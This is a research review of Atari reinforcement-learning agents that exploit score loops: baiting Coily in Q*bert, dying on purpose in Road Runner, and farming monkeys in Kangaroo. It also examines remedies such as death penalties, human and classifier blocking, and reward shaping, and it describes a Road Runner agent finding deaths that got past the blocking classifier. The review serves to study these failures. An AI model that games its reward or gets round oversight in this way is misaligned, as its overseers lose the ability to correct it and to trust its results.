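The agent has one kind of reward that continues past game over, a bonus for unfamiliar screens. It measures unfamiliarity with two neural networks. One has random, fixed settings and turns each screen into a list of numbers, and the other learns to predict those numbers. The bonus is the prediction error, which is large for screens unlike those the second network has trained on.

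To explain why this bonus should still count after a game over, the paper describes a player called Alice who tries a difficult move to reach a secret room. If a game over cut off all future reward, Alice might become too cautious to try. Her actual loss is the time it takes to replay rooms she already knows and no longer finds interesting.

An agent can earn the same points again in a new game, but rooms it has already seen remain familiar. If it keeps ending the game to see the first room again, its novelty bonus shrinks each time, so the cycle soon stops being worthwhile. The agent therefore makes two estimates, one for points up to game over and one for novelty across games, and adds them.

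Burda and colleagues found that agents trained only on a novelty bonus explored more rooms when the bonus continued past game over, and one run reached 21. When the agents also received the game's points, they still explored more rooms with the continuing bonus, but their average scores were similar.

The novelty bonus can make dying attractive at first. In one recorded game, several of its peaks came when the agent lost a life. This attraction fades as deaths become familiar too.

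*AtariBench* (2026), a test of vision-language models, which take in pictures and text, resets games in much the way Burda and colleagues warn about. It gives each model 30 seconds and restarts the game immediately if it ends early. The designers stopped ending runs at game over because scores depended too much on how cautious the prompt made the model. In their earlier set-up, a prompt with a warning about losing three lives and an instruction to put avoiding hits first raised the average reward of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 177.9 to 195.4.

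A fixed window with restarts is harmless in a test because the model doesn't learn from the points. If someone trained an agent on the total across restarts, the agent would lose only the points it could otherwise have earned in that time when a game ended quickly.

### Ranking whole games or learning from each step

An evolution strategy ranks copies of a network by their total scores, so it doesn't need to determine which action earned which points. Suppose one copy gives up a life in the first minute, losing 300 points, and as a result earns 1,000 extra points in the tenth minute. Its total is 700 points higher than that of an otherwise identical copy that kept the life, so it ranks higher.

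An agent that learns from each step has to connect the death to points that arrive nine minutes later, or 8,100 steps at 15 decisions a second. With a discount factor of 0.999, the 1,000 points are worth about 0.3 of a point at the moment of death, and with 0.99 they are worth practically nothing. Chrabaszcz and colleagues list long-term foresight as one advantage of evolution strategies, but don't test it on sacrifices.

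Step-by-step learning works much better when the points come soon after the restart. DQN's target uses its existing estimate for the next situation, so it can learn from a death without waiting to see what follows. An agent usually has good estimates for the early part of a game because it has played that part so often. Once it has a good estimate for the restart point, one accidental death can begin to raise the estimate for dying. DQN also keeps a large memory of recent steps, so it can train on the same death repeatedly.

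The value of points earned after the restart has to travel back through any pause between the death and the restart. The usual DQN update moves value back only one step at a time. Saunders and colleagues' A3C agent used stretches of 20 steps, which moves it back faster.

The two methods also try new behaviour differently. DQN mostly takes the action it rates highest and occasionally takes a random one. If a random action sends Q\*bert over the edge, he will probably not do the same on his next life. Chrabaszcz and colleagues instead change the network itself and always take the action it rates highest. A changed network that tends to jump off the edge when Coily is close will do so again whenever the screen looks similar, so its score in its first game can include points from many such jumps.

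Whole-game ranking gives much less information for the amount of play it uses. Each copy plays one game and gets one score, which also reflects luck and its mistakes elsewhere in the game. A copy that makes a useful jump can rank low because it played the rest of the game badly.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues let episodes continue after a death. If the bait jump were an ordinary fatal jump, this setting would determine whether the agent could learn the loop. A copy whose episode ended at its first jump would get only the 500 points for Coily and would rank below any copy that finished the pyramid. The setting may not have mattered for the actual bait loop, since that jump apparently doesn't lower the life count.

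Exploiting Q\*bert doesn't require an evolution strategy either. In 2017, before the Freiburg study, Machado and colleagues mentioned that agents could exploit bugs in the game with a precisely timed sequence of actions, crediting the researcher Ziyu Wang for the information. They didn't specify the bugs or the kind of agent.

### Random actions and imprecise timing

Random actions kill an agent much more often than they carry it to a later level. According to Castro and colleagues, DQN's published settings make it act at random on 10% of training steps after an initial period of heavier exploration, while the settings for C51, Rainbow and IQN use 1%.

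In a hypothetical level with 20 moments at which a random action is fatal, an agent that otherwise plays perfectly would get through 12% of the time if 10% of its actions were random, and 82% of the time if 1% were. The first agent would often die and restart, but would see little of the next level. Reducing the random actions helps an agent get further once it can play the level, but it also tries fewer new things. Real games differ in how often a wrong move kills.

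Toromanoff and colleagues blame weak exploration for the agent's behavior in Kangaroo. They add that clipping rewards may make the problem worse, because reaching a new level then counts for no more than any other reward.

They also tried collecting experience with ten copies of the agent at once. In Asterix, the score rose from 28,015 to 274,491. They suggest that the extra variety may keep an agent from settling on a poor policy, but the ten copies together also played about six times as many frames. The team tested only Asterix, Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders, none of which is on its list of games with loops.

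Luck also plays a large part. Runs with identical settings can end very differently, as the spread of scores in Q\*bert showed, so one run without a loop is poor evidence that a setting prevents loops.

Randomness can also come from the game software. Machado and colleagues introduced "sticky actions" to stop agents from scoring well by memorising a sequence of moves. On each frame, the emulator has a 25% chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of the new one. In Asterix, an algorithm that memorised moves this way fell from 6,909 points to 308, while DQN fell only from 3,501 to 3,123.

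Sticky actions, which here give each frame a 25% chance of repeating the previous action, should disrupt a trick that depends on exact timing. The network that set off the blinking pyramid in Q\*bert already failed to do so in most of its games when only the starting delay varied. A loop that tolerates short delays should survive, because a new action takes effect on the first frame 75% of the time and by the second frame 94% of the time. Toromanoff and colleagues used the same 25% setting, and their agents still found loops in Bank Heist and four other games.

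### Discount factors in use

*Observe and Look Further* gives 0.99 as the usual discount factor on Atari and describes it as a horizon of about 100 steps, or just under seven seconds at four frames a step. The paper adds a term to its training method that lets its agent use 0.999, which extends the horizon to 1,000 steps, or about 67 seconds. *When should agents explore?* (2021) uses 0.997, which by the same measure gives a horizon of about 333 steps.

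A higher discount factor gives more weight to the end of a level, but also to points collected after a restart. If an agent has to travel for 200 steps after a death to reach the next points, those points keep 13% of their value at a discount factor of 0.99, 55% at 0.997 and 82% at 0.999. A low discount factor can therefore make an agent miss a slow replay loop as well as a distant level.

Burda and colleagues found that a higher discount factor for the game's points improved their agent's performance in Montezuma's Revenge. This may not hold for games with loops, because points in Montezuma's Revenge are so rare that the agent has little to gain by going back for them.

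### Time limits

The time limit partly determines whether an evolution strategy favors a loop. Suppose ordinary play earns 10,000 points before the agent dies, while a loop earns 500 points every ten seconds until the game ends. The loop's score passes that of ordinary play after 3 minutes and 20 seconds, so with a shorter limit, copies of the agent that loop rank below copies that play normally. With Chrabaszcz and colleagues' limit of 25,000 steps, this loop would earn about 83,000 points.

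The same limit caps a step-by-step learner's score but hardly affects its choices, including whether to repeat a loop. Thirty minutes is 27,000 steps, far more than the agent takes into account even with a discount factor of 0.999, and the screen doesn't show how much time is left.

Researchers disagree about whether to limit how long each game can last. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* calls the proposal to remove the limit unreasonable, because agents can loop forever in games like Kangaroo, and argues that a 30-minute limit also rewards agents for scoring quickly. Toromanoff and colleagues object that a limit makes good agents hard to tell apart, since they all reach the highest score possible in that time.

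Toromanoff and colleagues tested the same agents with different limits on episode length. Their combined agent's mean score rose from 17.6% of the human world record at five minutes to 20.2% at 30 minutes and 30.9% with no limit. Its median rose only from 2.6% to 3.1%. A few games in which the agent can survive almost indefinitely probably account for most of the rise in the mean. The Bank Heist loop can't have contributed much, because they say it kept the agent from reaching a good score.

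A long episode time limit can also let one loop take up most of an agent's training. Training for 200 million frames amounts to about 926 hours of play. With a 100-hour limit, an agent that loops without dying could spend all of that time in ten episodes. A 30-minute limit would give it at least 1,850 episodes, but it would start each one with the policy that led it into the loop.

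## What has been tried to stop the loops, and did it work?

The clearest success is in Kangaroo, where agents finished the level after researchers added a reward for moving towards the joey. The results are weaker in Road Runner. Agents still died on Level 1 despite a very large penalty for dying there, and a classifier that blocked fatal moves made those deaths 50 times rarer but didn't eliminate them.

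### A penalty for dying

In the earlier Road Runner example, getting caught by the Coyote was worth 9.8 to the agent and continuing to run was worth 1.6. An immediate penalty of more than 8.2 for getting caught would make it better to keep running. Researchers don't know these values in advance, and the values change as the agent learns, so the safe choice is a penalty larger than anything the agent could earn.

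Saunders and colleagues first had a person block the agent's fatal moves on Level 1. After that, the agent was free to die there, but each death brought a penalty. They set the penalty 15,000 above the best return their agents had achieved without oversight, so no replay could make up for a death.

The agent died on Level 1 much less often than one without oversight, but its death rate didn't appear to be falling to zero. At random times it got stuck with a policy that made it die quickly. The large penalties for dying lowered its return, so these deaths don't look like part of the replay loop. The penalty may have removed the incentive for the loop, and the remaining deaths may have been mistakes.

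The team used Pong to find out why an agent repeats a mistake it was heavily penalized for. They made the bottom of the screen, which has no significance in the ordinary game, a forbidden zone. Once an agent learns to stay out of the zone, it stops collecting examples of the penalty. Training keeps adjusting its network on other situations, and eventually the agent no longer avoids the zone.

To test this, the researchers blocked an agent's forbidden moves and counted how often it attempted one. They switched off the agent's learning, its randomness in choosing actions, or both.

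| How the agent chooses | Attempts per episode, still learning | Attempts per episode, learning off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by the network's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness from the agent's choices increased its attempts at forbidden actions while it was still learning, which suggests that random choices were not the cause. Only switching off learning reduced the attempts. In an ordinary agent that had already mastered Pong, the probability of a forbidden action kept drifting between one in a billion and three in ten.

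Saunders and colleagues didn't run this test on Road Runner. Forgetting could explain the deaths in that game too. But its fatal situations are more varied than entering a zone in Pong, so the agent may never have learned to recognise them all.

In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders adds that an agent has to make the mistake many times before it learns from the penalty, and that it keeps forgetting and relearning the lesson for as long as training continues. This matters less to someone who only wants a finished Atari player, because they can stop the training. They would still have to check that they hadn't stopped it at a point when the agent had forgotten the lesson.

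Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, proposed a remedy for the forgetting. A second model learns to predict whether a catastrophe is close, and its prediction lowers the values the agent learns from. They report improvements on several Atari games and prove a limit on how much average return the agent can lose this way. A model that treated every death as a catastrophe would also discourage the agent from losing a life when doing so is worthwhile.

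Clipping rewards causes a more basic problem, because it limits the penalty for losing a life to 1, the same size as the reward for a single seed, so replaying a section with five seeds would still be worth losing a life. Saunders and colleagues ran into this limit in Space Invaders, where clipping kept the penalty from exceeding what the agent stood to gain.

### Blocking the fatal move

Their second method kept the penalty but also blocked the move. For the first 4.5 hours of training, a person watched a slowed-down game. In Road Runner, any move the person judged fatal was blocked, and the agent received the penalty and had to choose again.

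The team then trained a classifier to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours. They set it to block doubtful moves, since missing a fatal move was worse than blocking a safe one. The classifier didn't learn after that, so it couldn't forget which moves to block, even if the agent did.

This ended the forbidden behaviour in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, it cut deaths on Level 1 from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000. At that rate, there would still be about 1,600 deaths in 16 million frames of training.

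An earlier classifier failed to recognise some ways of dying. The team spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the classifier's 20,000 training frames and retrained it, which reduced the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001.

These rates count every death on Level 1, including accidents, so they don't measure how much the agent was looping. Saunders and colleagues don't report whether the remaining deaths led to replays that earned extra points.

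The agent with blocking also earned much more reward than the one with only a penalty. Some of that gap probably comes from the penalties, which the team seems to have counted in the plotted reward. Still, the team saw no sign that blocking made the games harder to learn.

The main cost is the person's time, which they estimate as

$$C = t \times \rho \times N$$

Here t is the time a person needs for each observation, N is the number of catastrophes the classifier needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe. In Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, ρ rose to around 100,000. Collecting 120 examples at that rate would take about 110 days.

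The human time needed also depends on where in the game the deaths happen. Deaths on Level 1 come early, so a person can start labelling them at once. Saunders and colleagues estimate that watching for falls from ledges throughout Montezuma's Revenge would take at least a year, because an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges. According to a shorter account of their work, Space Invaders needed 4 hours of labelling instead of 125 hours of watching.

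Blocking can also change where the agent goes. When a person stopped the Space Invaders agent from shooting its left-hand barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it had learned it would not be penalized. Collecting examples at the other barriers would have taken an estimated 70 hours, so the team started some episodes with the agent in the middle or on the right.

The method suits catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment. On Level 1 of Road Runner, for example, the player can do so by running away from the Coyote. It's hard to see how the method would work in Kangaroo, because no single punch is a mistake and the problem is that the agent never goes upstairs.

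*Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021) proposes an automatic blocker that doesn't need human labels. It looks a limited number of steps ahead and stops moves that would break a safety rule. The researchers wrote 43 such rules and found that all the top-performing algorithms broke some of them. The blocker made every agent safer and added little computation. Average rewards rose only marginally, so learning from the score gives an agent little incentive to follow the rules without the blocker.

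### Ending the episode at a death

Life-loss termination removes the incentive for a replay loop and needs no labels. Ending a DQN agent's episode when it loses a life acts as a penalty equal to what the agent expected to earn from its next life, which was 11.88 in the Road Runner example. The penalty grows if the replay becomes more valuable, and reward clipping doesn't limit it.

The same deduction applies to deaths that a good player would choose. Suppose the hero has a spare life and needs to get back to a door 40 seconds away, where he would reappear at once if he died. Dying may be the best move, but the agent can't learn this because its return never includes the points it earns behind the door. Go-Explore ended episodes at the first death despite this drawback.

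The setting can even encourage dying when an agent loses points by staying alive. If the agent expects to lose 5 points over the rest of a life and death counts as 0, dying is the better choice. Few Atari games take points away like this, but a researcher could create the problem by adding a small penalty for every step to discourage dawdling.

### Changing the reward in Kangaroo

Neither rule about deaths gives the Kangaroo agent a reason to climb. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes an attempt to provide one. Its agents, called SCoBots, receive a list of the objects on the screen and the relations between them, such as distances, instead of pictures. They choose actions with a decision tree that a person can read.

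The route to the joey zigzags up through the floors, so the agent gets extra reward for moving right on one floor and left on the next, in proportion to the distance covered, and a smaller amount for moving up. Walking back subtracts as much reward as walking forward added, so the kangaroo gains nothing by pacing back and forth.

The agents trained for 20 million frames, with three runs for each kind.

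| Player | Kangaroo score | Completed the level |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,035 | Not reported |
| SCoBots with guidance | 4,050 ± 218 | Yes, 100% |
| SCoBots without guidance | 2,777 ± 1,332 | No |
| PPO from pictures, same game settings | 790 ± 281 | No |
| PPO from pictures, older game settings | 13,297 ± 1,111 | Not reported |

The guided agents finished the level and scored more than the unguided ones. This fits poorly with the paper's explanation that punching monkeys earns more in total than climbing to the joey. The result would make sense if the unguided agents were stuck in a local optimum. But the PPO agents trained under the older settings scored three times as much as the guided SCoBots, and without knowing how they did it, nobody can rule out a loop that earns more points than finishing the level.

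The extra reward may not explain all of the improvement, because the guidance also removed information and actions that the researchers considered unimportant. In Kangaroo, the guided agents received information about only the two nearest objects and had fewer moves to choose from. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of these changes from the effect of the reward.

The reward code may also create a small loop. It gives zero reward on the step after a "crash", which probably means a lost life. If so, a kangaroo that dies on an upper floor keeps the reward for her climb and can earn it again from the bottom, up to twice with three lives. The guided agents evidently didn't get stuck in this loop, since they finished the level.

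In Skiing, the same researchers did create an unwanted behaviour when they rewarded the agent for its position relative to the two flags of the next gate. The agent learned to stop between the flags. After they added a reward for speed, agents scored an average of −6,530, compared with −23,004 without guidance and −4,336 for people.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) distinguishes bonuses the agent can earn only once from bonuses it can earn on every step. A one-time bonus, such as one for first reaching a new floor, can't build up through repetition, though it can still change which route is best. A bonus on every step is riskier because it can reward the agent for prolonging the episode.

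### Rewards that can't create a loop

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out a form of extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged. The researcher gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher the closer the agent is to the goal. Moving from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

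They traced some well-known bugs to extra rewards that lack this form. In slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes a 1998 case in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

A loop of three states shows the difference. Let A, B and C have potentials of 0, 3 and 6, with a discount factor of 0.99. One kind of bonus gives the agent a reward of 3 for each move towards the goal and nothing for going back to A.

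| Move | Bonus for progress only | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 3 | 0.99 × 3 − 0 = 2.97 |
| B to C | 3 | 0.99 × 6 − 3 = 2.94 |
| C to A | 0 | 0.99 × 0 − 6 = −6 |
| Whole lap, discounted | 5.97 | 0 |

The potential-based rewards cancel because each intermediate potential enters the episode's discounted sum twice, once added and once subtracted, leaving only the potentials of the first and last situations. If the last one is zero, as the theory requires at game over, the extra reward adds up to −Φ of the starting situation, whatever the agent did in between.

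For the same reason, shaping can't remove a loop that is already optimal. In the invented game with a discount factor of 0.99, the loop was worth 577 and finishing levels was worth 91. If the starting situation has a potential of −300, both values rise by 300, to 877 and 391, so the loop is still worth 486 more. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that policies keep the same ranking whether or not the potential is a good guide to the goal.

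Removing an optimal loop therefore requires changing which policy is best. Researchers can do this with a different reward, though that reward can also create a new loop, or by other means, such as raising the discount factor.

Shaping can help more when the loop is only a local optimum. It can reward progress long before the agent reaches the points on the next level, which might help a Road Runner agent that would score more on Level 2 if it learned to play there.

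How much this helps depends on the potential. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested it on small grid mazes with an agent that sees only the squares around it. In a maze with a line of lava, agents learned faster with a potential based on the shortest walkable path, but a potential based on straight-line distance gave no clear benefit. None of the 20 agents given a bonus for progress only learned the task. Under that bonus, stepping back and forth between two squares forever was worth about 2.0, at least as much as reaching the goal.

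Even the shortest-path potential didn't always prevent loops. In a maze without lava, some agents with the smaller field of view got stuck circling and never learned to reach the goal. The theorem only covers which policy is best, so it doesn't guarantee that training will find that policy.

The straight-line potential also more than doubled deaths in the lava early in training. The potentials were negative and rose towards zero at the goal, but death also had a potential of zero because it ended the episode. Halfway along the path, stepping into lava earned about +0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about +0.12. Dying was never the best policy overall, but an agent that had barely begun to learn was still rewarded for it. An Atari researcher who used such a potential and ended the episode at each lost life would create the same incentive to lose lives.

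Clipping can remove the guarantee. If training adds up the rewards at each step of the three-state loop and then keeps only the sign of each total, the rewards become +1, +1 and −1, and each lap earns about 1.01 instead of nothing. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists reward normalisation, a related way of rescaling rewards, among the features of modern training that make it necessary to check whether the guarantee still holds.

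### Counting levels as well as points

These remedies help only if someone notices the loop. On a scale where random play is 0 and the human score is 100, the unguided SCoBots in Kangaroo reached 91 without completing the level. Their score alone would have suggested nearly human play, but the researchers found the problem by also reporting level completion.

The useful measure varies from game to game:

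| Game | What to report beside the score | What would reveal the known loop |
|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | Rounds completed | A rising score with no new rounds |
| Road Runner | Highest level reached and deaths on each level | Repeated deaths on Level 1 followed by more points |
| Kangaroo | Times the kangaroo reaches the joey | Thousands of points and no joey |

Counting levels wouldn't work in every game. In Bank Heist, the bonus comes back when the level changes, so the count could keep rising while the agent repeats its loop. Logging where the agent collects its points would work better there. Either measure is most trustworthy when the agent doesn't train on it, since otherwise it becomes another reward to exploit.

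Researchers can also test agents by changing the game after training. In 2025, Blüml and colleagues published a collection of more than 224 variations across over 33 games. In the version of Kangaroo without monkeys or coconuts, the kangaroo can score only by collecting fruit or reaching the joey, so the score is almost a measure of progress. SCoBots' performance fell the least when the games changed, by about 20% overall, but these comparisons still use scores, so researchers have to record separately whether an agent finishes a level.

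## Is a score loop bad play, and does the agent know it is dying?

Whether a score loop is bad play depends on whether you want the agent to finish the game or to collect points. Expert human players have farmed points on purpose too. There is no good evidence that any of these agents knows it is dying, and the Q\*bert agent probably isn't losing a life when it jumps.

### Two standards for the same play

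One argument that score loops are bad play is that the games' designers built levels for a player to get through, and an agent in a loop may never see most of them. Saunders and colleagues also describe the Road Runner loop as something "a human gamer would never be stuck in".

"Trial without Error" openly stipulates its own standard, counting a death on Level 1 of Road Runner as a catastrophe.

The agent was rewarded for scoring points, not for finishing anything. Luring Coily off the pyramid scores points, and Q\*bert's manual recommends doing it, though by using a flying disc.

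This defence is weaker for the fall itself, because Q\*bert's designers meant players to lose a life when they fall, and in the cartridge version they apparently don't. Road Runner's restarts and Kangaroo's monkeys seem to work as the programmers intended.

An agent can do well by one standard and badly by the other. In the 2025 study by Blüml and colleagues, people who had practised Kangaroo averaged 460 points, while agents trained with PPO averaged 13,525, about 29 times as many. The researchers had asked the people to maximise their score too, and paid them a bonus of up to £3 for doing well. Yet Blüml and colleagues consider agents in this game misaligned with human goals when judged by whether they rescue the joey.

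The reply shows that the agent didn't disobey anyone, but not that it plays well. The Road Runner loop looks like a fault by either standard, since later agents have scored far more points than the loop could plausibly produce.

### People who farm points

In Atari's 1979 arcade game Asteroids, the player shoots rocks until the screen is clear, and then a new wave arrives. Experts found that they could leave one or two rocks drifting and wait for the small flying saucer, which is worth 1,000 points. This became known as lurking.

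Asteroids normally gives an extra ship every 10,000 points, so ten small saucers earn one ship. In the earlier formula for risky loops, p/L is 0.1. A player who loses less than one ship per ten saucers gains ships faster than they lose them. Atari designed the 1981 sequel, Asteroids Deluxe, partly to stop players from doing this. A researcher who changes an agent's reward is also fixing the game.

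People have also farmed Coily on the Atari 2600, with nearly the same jump as the Q\*bert agent's.

People also have a reason to sacrifice lives in long arcade games. The arcade version of Q\*bert awards extra lives at scores set by the machine's operator. In February 2013, George Leutz played one game of it for 84 hours and 48 minutes and scored about 37 million points. The machine has no pause button, so he almost certainly had to let Q\*bert die whenever he took a break, using up lives he had saved.

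His scoring rate fits this. He averaged about 436,000 points an hour, compared with roughly 490,000 an hour three months earlier in a tournament game that lasted just under eight hours. Tiredness could also explain the difference.

Competitions can rule out this way of playing. Arcade tournaments typically limit extra lives, which keeps players from relying on a large reserve, and record keepers list Q\*bert tournament scores separately from marathon scores. In 1984 the tournament record was about 1.1 million points and the marathon record was about 33 million. Marathon players understood the game, but tournament organisers wanted to measure something else and needed an extra rule to do it.

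Saunders and colleagues are wrong if they mean that a person would never choose a loop, but they may be right that a person wouldn't get stuck in one. Leutz earned 1.5 million points on the first life of his tournament game, so he could play well without sacrificing lives. A person who lurks in Asteroids can shoot the last rock at any time, but a Kangaroo agent that has never learned to climb has no other way to play.

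### What "suicide" and "bait" claim

Saunders and colleagues write that the Road Runner agent learns to "intentionally kill itself". They also call it adversarial, because it found deaths that their classifier failed to block. But in the same passage they give a much more modest explanation, that the agent comes across a new way of dying through random exploration and training reinforces it.

They gave one of their Pong agents the name "catastrophe loving". This describes its training, in which they had rewarded it for entering the forbidden zone. Words like these are convenient, but they can suggest quite different things about what the network has learned:

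- **Habit.** The network responds to certain pictures with joystick movements that scored well in training.
- **Prediction.** It represents what will happen next, for example that Coily will follow Q\*bert over the edge.
- **Cost.** It represents losing a life as a loss, and gives one up because the points are worth more.

"Bait" implies at least a prediction, since you can't bait something unless you expect it to follow. "Suicide" implies that the agent knows its character will die and deliberately causes the death. Even an agent that treated losing a life as a drawback might know nothing about death, since it could treat lives as a supply that runs out, like fuel.

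For the Q\*bert agent, habit is the simplest explanation. Its network turns four pictures into an action, and training didn't require it to predict anything. The network doesn't receive the reward during play, because the evolution strategy uses the score only to rank whole networks. It could still have learned to make predictions about Coily if they helped the agent choose when to jump. But if the jump doesn't reduce the number of lives, the agent had no reason to learn to treat it as a loss.

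A3C trains the Road Runner agent to estimate future points, so the agent does make an explicit prediction. This is much less than knowing that it has died, because the network could give the restart point a high value without distinguishing a death from any other way of getting there.

The attempt to block this loop is the closest thing to a test of it under changed rules. Saunders and colleagues point out that replacing an agent's moves effectively changes how the game responds to it. Their agent eventually got around the block by waiting for the Coyote in the top right corner.

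This shows that the loop didn't depend on one fixed series of movements, but the agent wasn't necessarily looking for a way to die. Training continued throughout, so if the network already gave the restart point a high value, one accidental death that got past the classifier could have started the loop again.

### Does a Breakout agent know about tunnels?

Researchers have tested a similar claim in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A good player can dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks and send the ball above it, where the ball quickly destroys many more. DQN's developers had suggested that their agent was learning to do this.

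Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018), in *TOYBOX*, rewrote the game so that they could stop it at any point, change something and start it again. They trained two PPO agents, one for 10 million steps and one for 50 million. The 50-million-step agent averaged 777 points out of a possible 864.

They then gave the agents walls with a tunnel that was complete except for one brick, and repeated this for every brick in the wall, with 30 trials each. An agent that understood tunnels should have aimed at the remaining brick wherever it was. Instead, both agents sent the ball to their usual places regardless of the wall, the first to the right side of the screen and the second to the centre column.

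Foley and colleagues rejected the claim that the agents seek out tunnels. The agents did much better on another test, in which the ball started at angles they might never have seen. They had learned a general skill for returning the ball, but not for aiming it. In some trials, the better agent kept hitting the ball straight up and down the middle in a loop that scored no points.

Foley and colleagues also partly defend such agents. They say that if an agent will only ever play the game it trained on, it is perfectly reasonable for its policy to fit only that game. The problem comes when researchers claim that the agent reasons or generalises, because a score of 777 in Breakout is good evidence that it can play the game but poor evidence that it has a plan.

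### What happened when the rules changed

The 2025 study by Blüml and colleagues applied this kind of test to many more games, scoring agents on 17 original Atari games and 32 altered versions. The agents had trained only on the originals. The team ran 30 episodes for each version and averaged the middle half of the scores so that a few extreme games would not distort the result. The human players had 15 minutes on each version.

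Three of the altered games matter most here because earlier researchers had reported score exploits or loops in the originals. The team removed the monkeys and coconuts from Kangaroo and the enemies from Seaquest. In Bank Heist, they replaced two of the banks with police cars and raised the reward for robbing a bank.

| Player | Kangaroo, original → altered | Seaquest, original → altered | Bank Heist, original → altered |
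|---|---|---|---|
| People | 460 → 2,431 | 2,626 → 12,192 | 269 → 242 |
| DQN | 9,669 → 19 | 5,916 → 268 | 1,064 → 0 |
| PPO | 13,525 → 0 | 1,836 → 0 | 1,062 → 0 |
| IMPALA | 6,244 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 388 → 0 |

The Kangaroo scores match the 2024 experiment, and Seaquest shows the same pattern. With no enemies to shoot in Seaquest, the agents scored little or nothing, while people scored nearly five times as much as before. This again fits agents that had learned little besides farming enemies for points.

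IMPALA also seems to have followed a fixed routine in the original Seaquest, since the 95% confidence interval for its scores runs only from 945 to 958. It could have fired from the sea bed until its oxygen ran out, as evolved agents did in 2018, but the paper doesn't describe how it played.

To compare changes across games, Blüml and colleagues subtract the score of random play and calculate

$$\text{change} = \frac{(M_{\text{altered}} - R_{\text{altered}}) - (M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}})}{|M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}}|}$$

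M is the player's score and R is the score of random play on the same version. In Kangaroo, this gives −100% for PPO and about +429% for people.

People don't always adapt well either. When Blüml and colleagues changed the maze in Ms. Pac-Man, the average human score fell from 997 to 674, a drop of 37% by this formula, while PPO's score fell by 98%. They suggest that the players were tired, or that they had learned a safe route that no longer worked. People can also come to rely on a routine, but much less than PPO did.

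### Why a lower score isn't proof

Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents choose "the right actions for the wrong reasons". A drop in score can't establish this for any one game, because a change in color alone can cause one. When the researchers turned the paddle and ball in Breakout red, which changes none of the rules, PPO's score fell from 391 to 4. When they turned all the blocks red instead, PPO scored 413.

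So an agent can fail because the picture looks different, even when everything it learned about the game is still true. This might explain the Seaquest and Bank Heist results as well as Kangaroo's.

The human comparison has problems too. People always played the altered game second, so they had more practice, and they could keep learning while they played, whereas the agents' networks were fixed. People also got instructions in words, which no agent did. The paper's example instructions, for Freeway, explain the goal of the game and mention the change.

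This makes the study better evidence that people can switch to another way of playing than that the agents understand nothing. It also didn't test either of the loops that involve jumping or dying on purpose, because Q\*bert and Road Runner aren't among its 17 games. The team recorded scores in those 17 games without checking whether the agents were looping. Foley and colleagues didn't test a known score loop either.

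### Testing the jump and the death

A good test would change what happens after the agent acts, but keep the picture familiar until then. In Q\*bert, a researcher could edit the console's memory so that Coily stays on the pyramid when the agent jumps. It would be better to do this on the original cartridge than in a rewritten game, because the jump depends on a bug, and Foley and colleagues say that copying Atari games bug for bug is nearly impossible.

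The result would need careful interpretation because the Q\*bert network has no memory. It would probably jump again the next time the same picture appeared, even if it had originally learned to predict that Coily would follow. The Road Runner agent has a memory, so it could in principle detect that a trick had stopped working and change its behaviour without further training.

Moving the characters would tell us more about the Q\*bert agent. The researcher could place Q\*bert and Coily side by side at each edge of the pyramid, much as Foley and colleagues tested every brick, and then swap Coily for an enemy that doesn't chase Q\*bert. Here is what each explanation would lead you to expect, with a test of spare lives in Road Runner added:

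| Change | Habit | Prediction | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coily waits at an unfamiliar edge | The agent mostly jumps at its usual spot | It jumps wherever it expects Coily to follow | It also takes account of whether the fall costs a life |
| A similar-looking enemy that doesn't follow | It may jump anyway | It doesn't jump for the points | It doesn't jump for the points |
| The Road Runner agent has one life left instead of three | It dies as readily as before | It may die as readily as before | It stops dying on purpose |

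The last row gives the best test of whether a life means anything to the agent. A deliberate death can gain the agent points while it has lives left, but on the last life it ends the game. Researchers could look for a difference without changing the rules, by logging how many lives remain at each death in Road Runner. Saunders and colleagues don't report this.

If the agent stopped dying on its last life, this could still be habit, because the network may have learned a different response to a screen that shows no spare lives. To check, a researcher could change only the number of lives on the screen, including to numbers the agent never saw in training. They could also look for a record of the remaining lives inside the network, alter it and see whether the agent stopped dying. If it did, it would be reasonable to say that the agent treats a life as something it can give up for points, though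 this wouldn't show that the agent knows what dying is.
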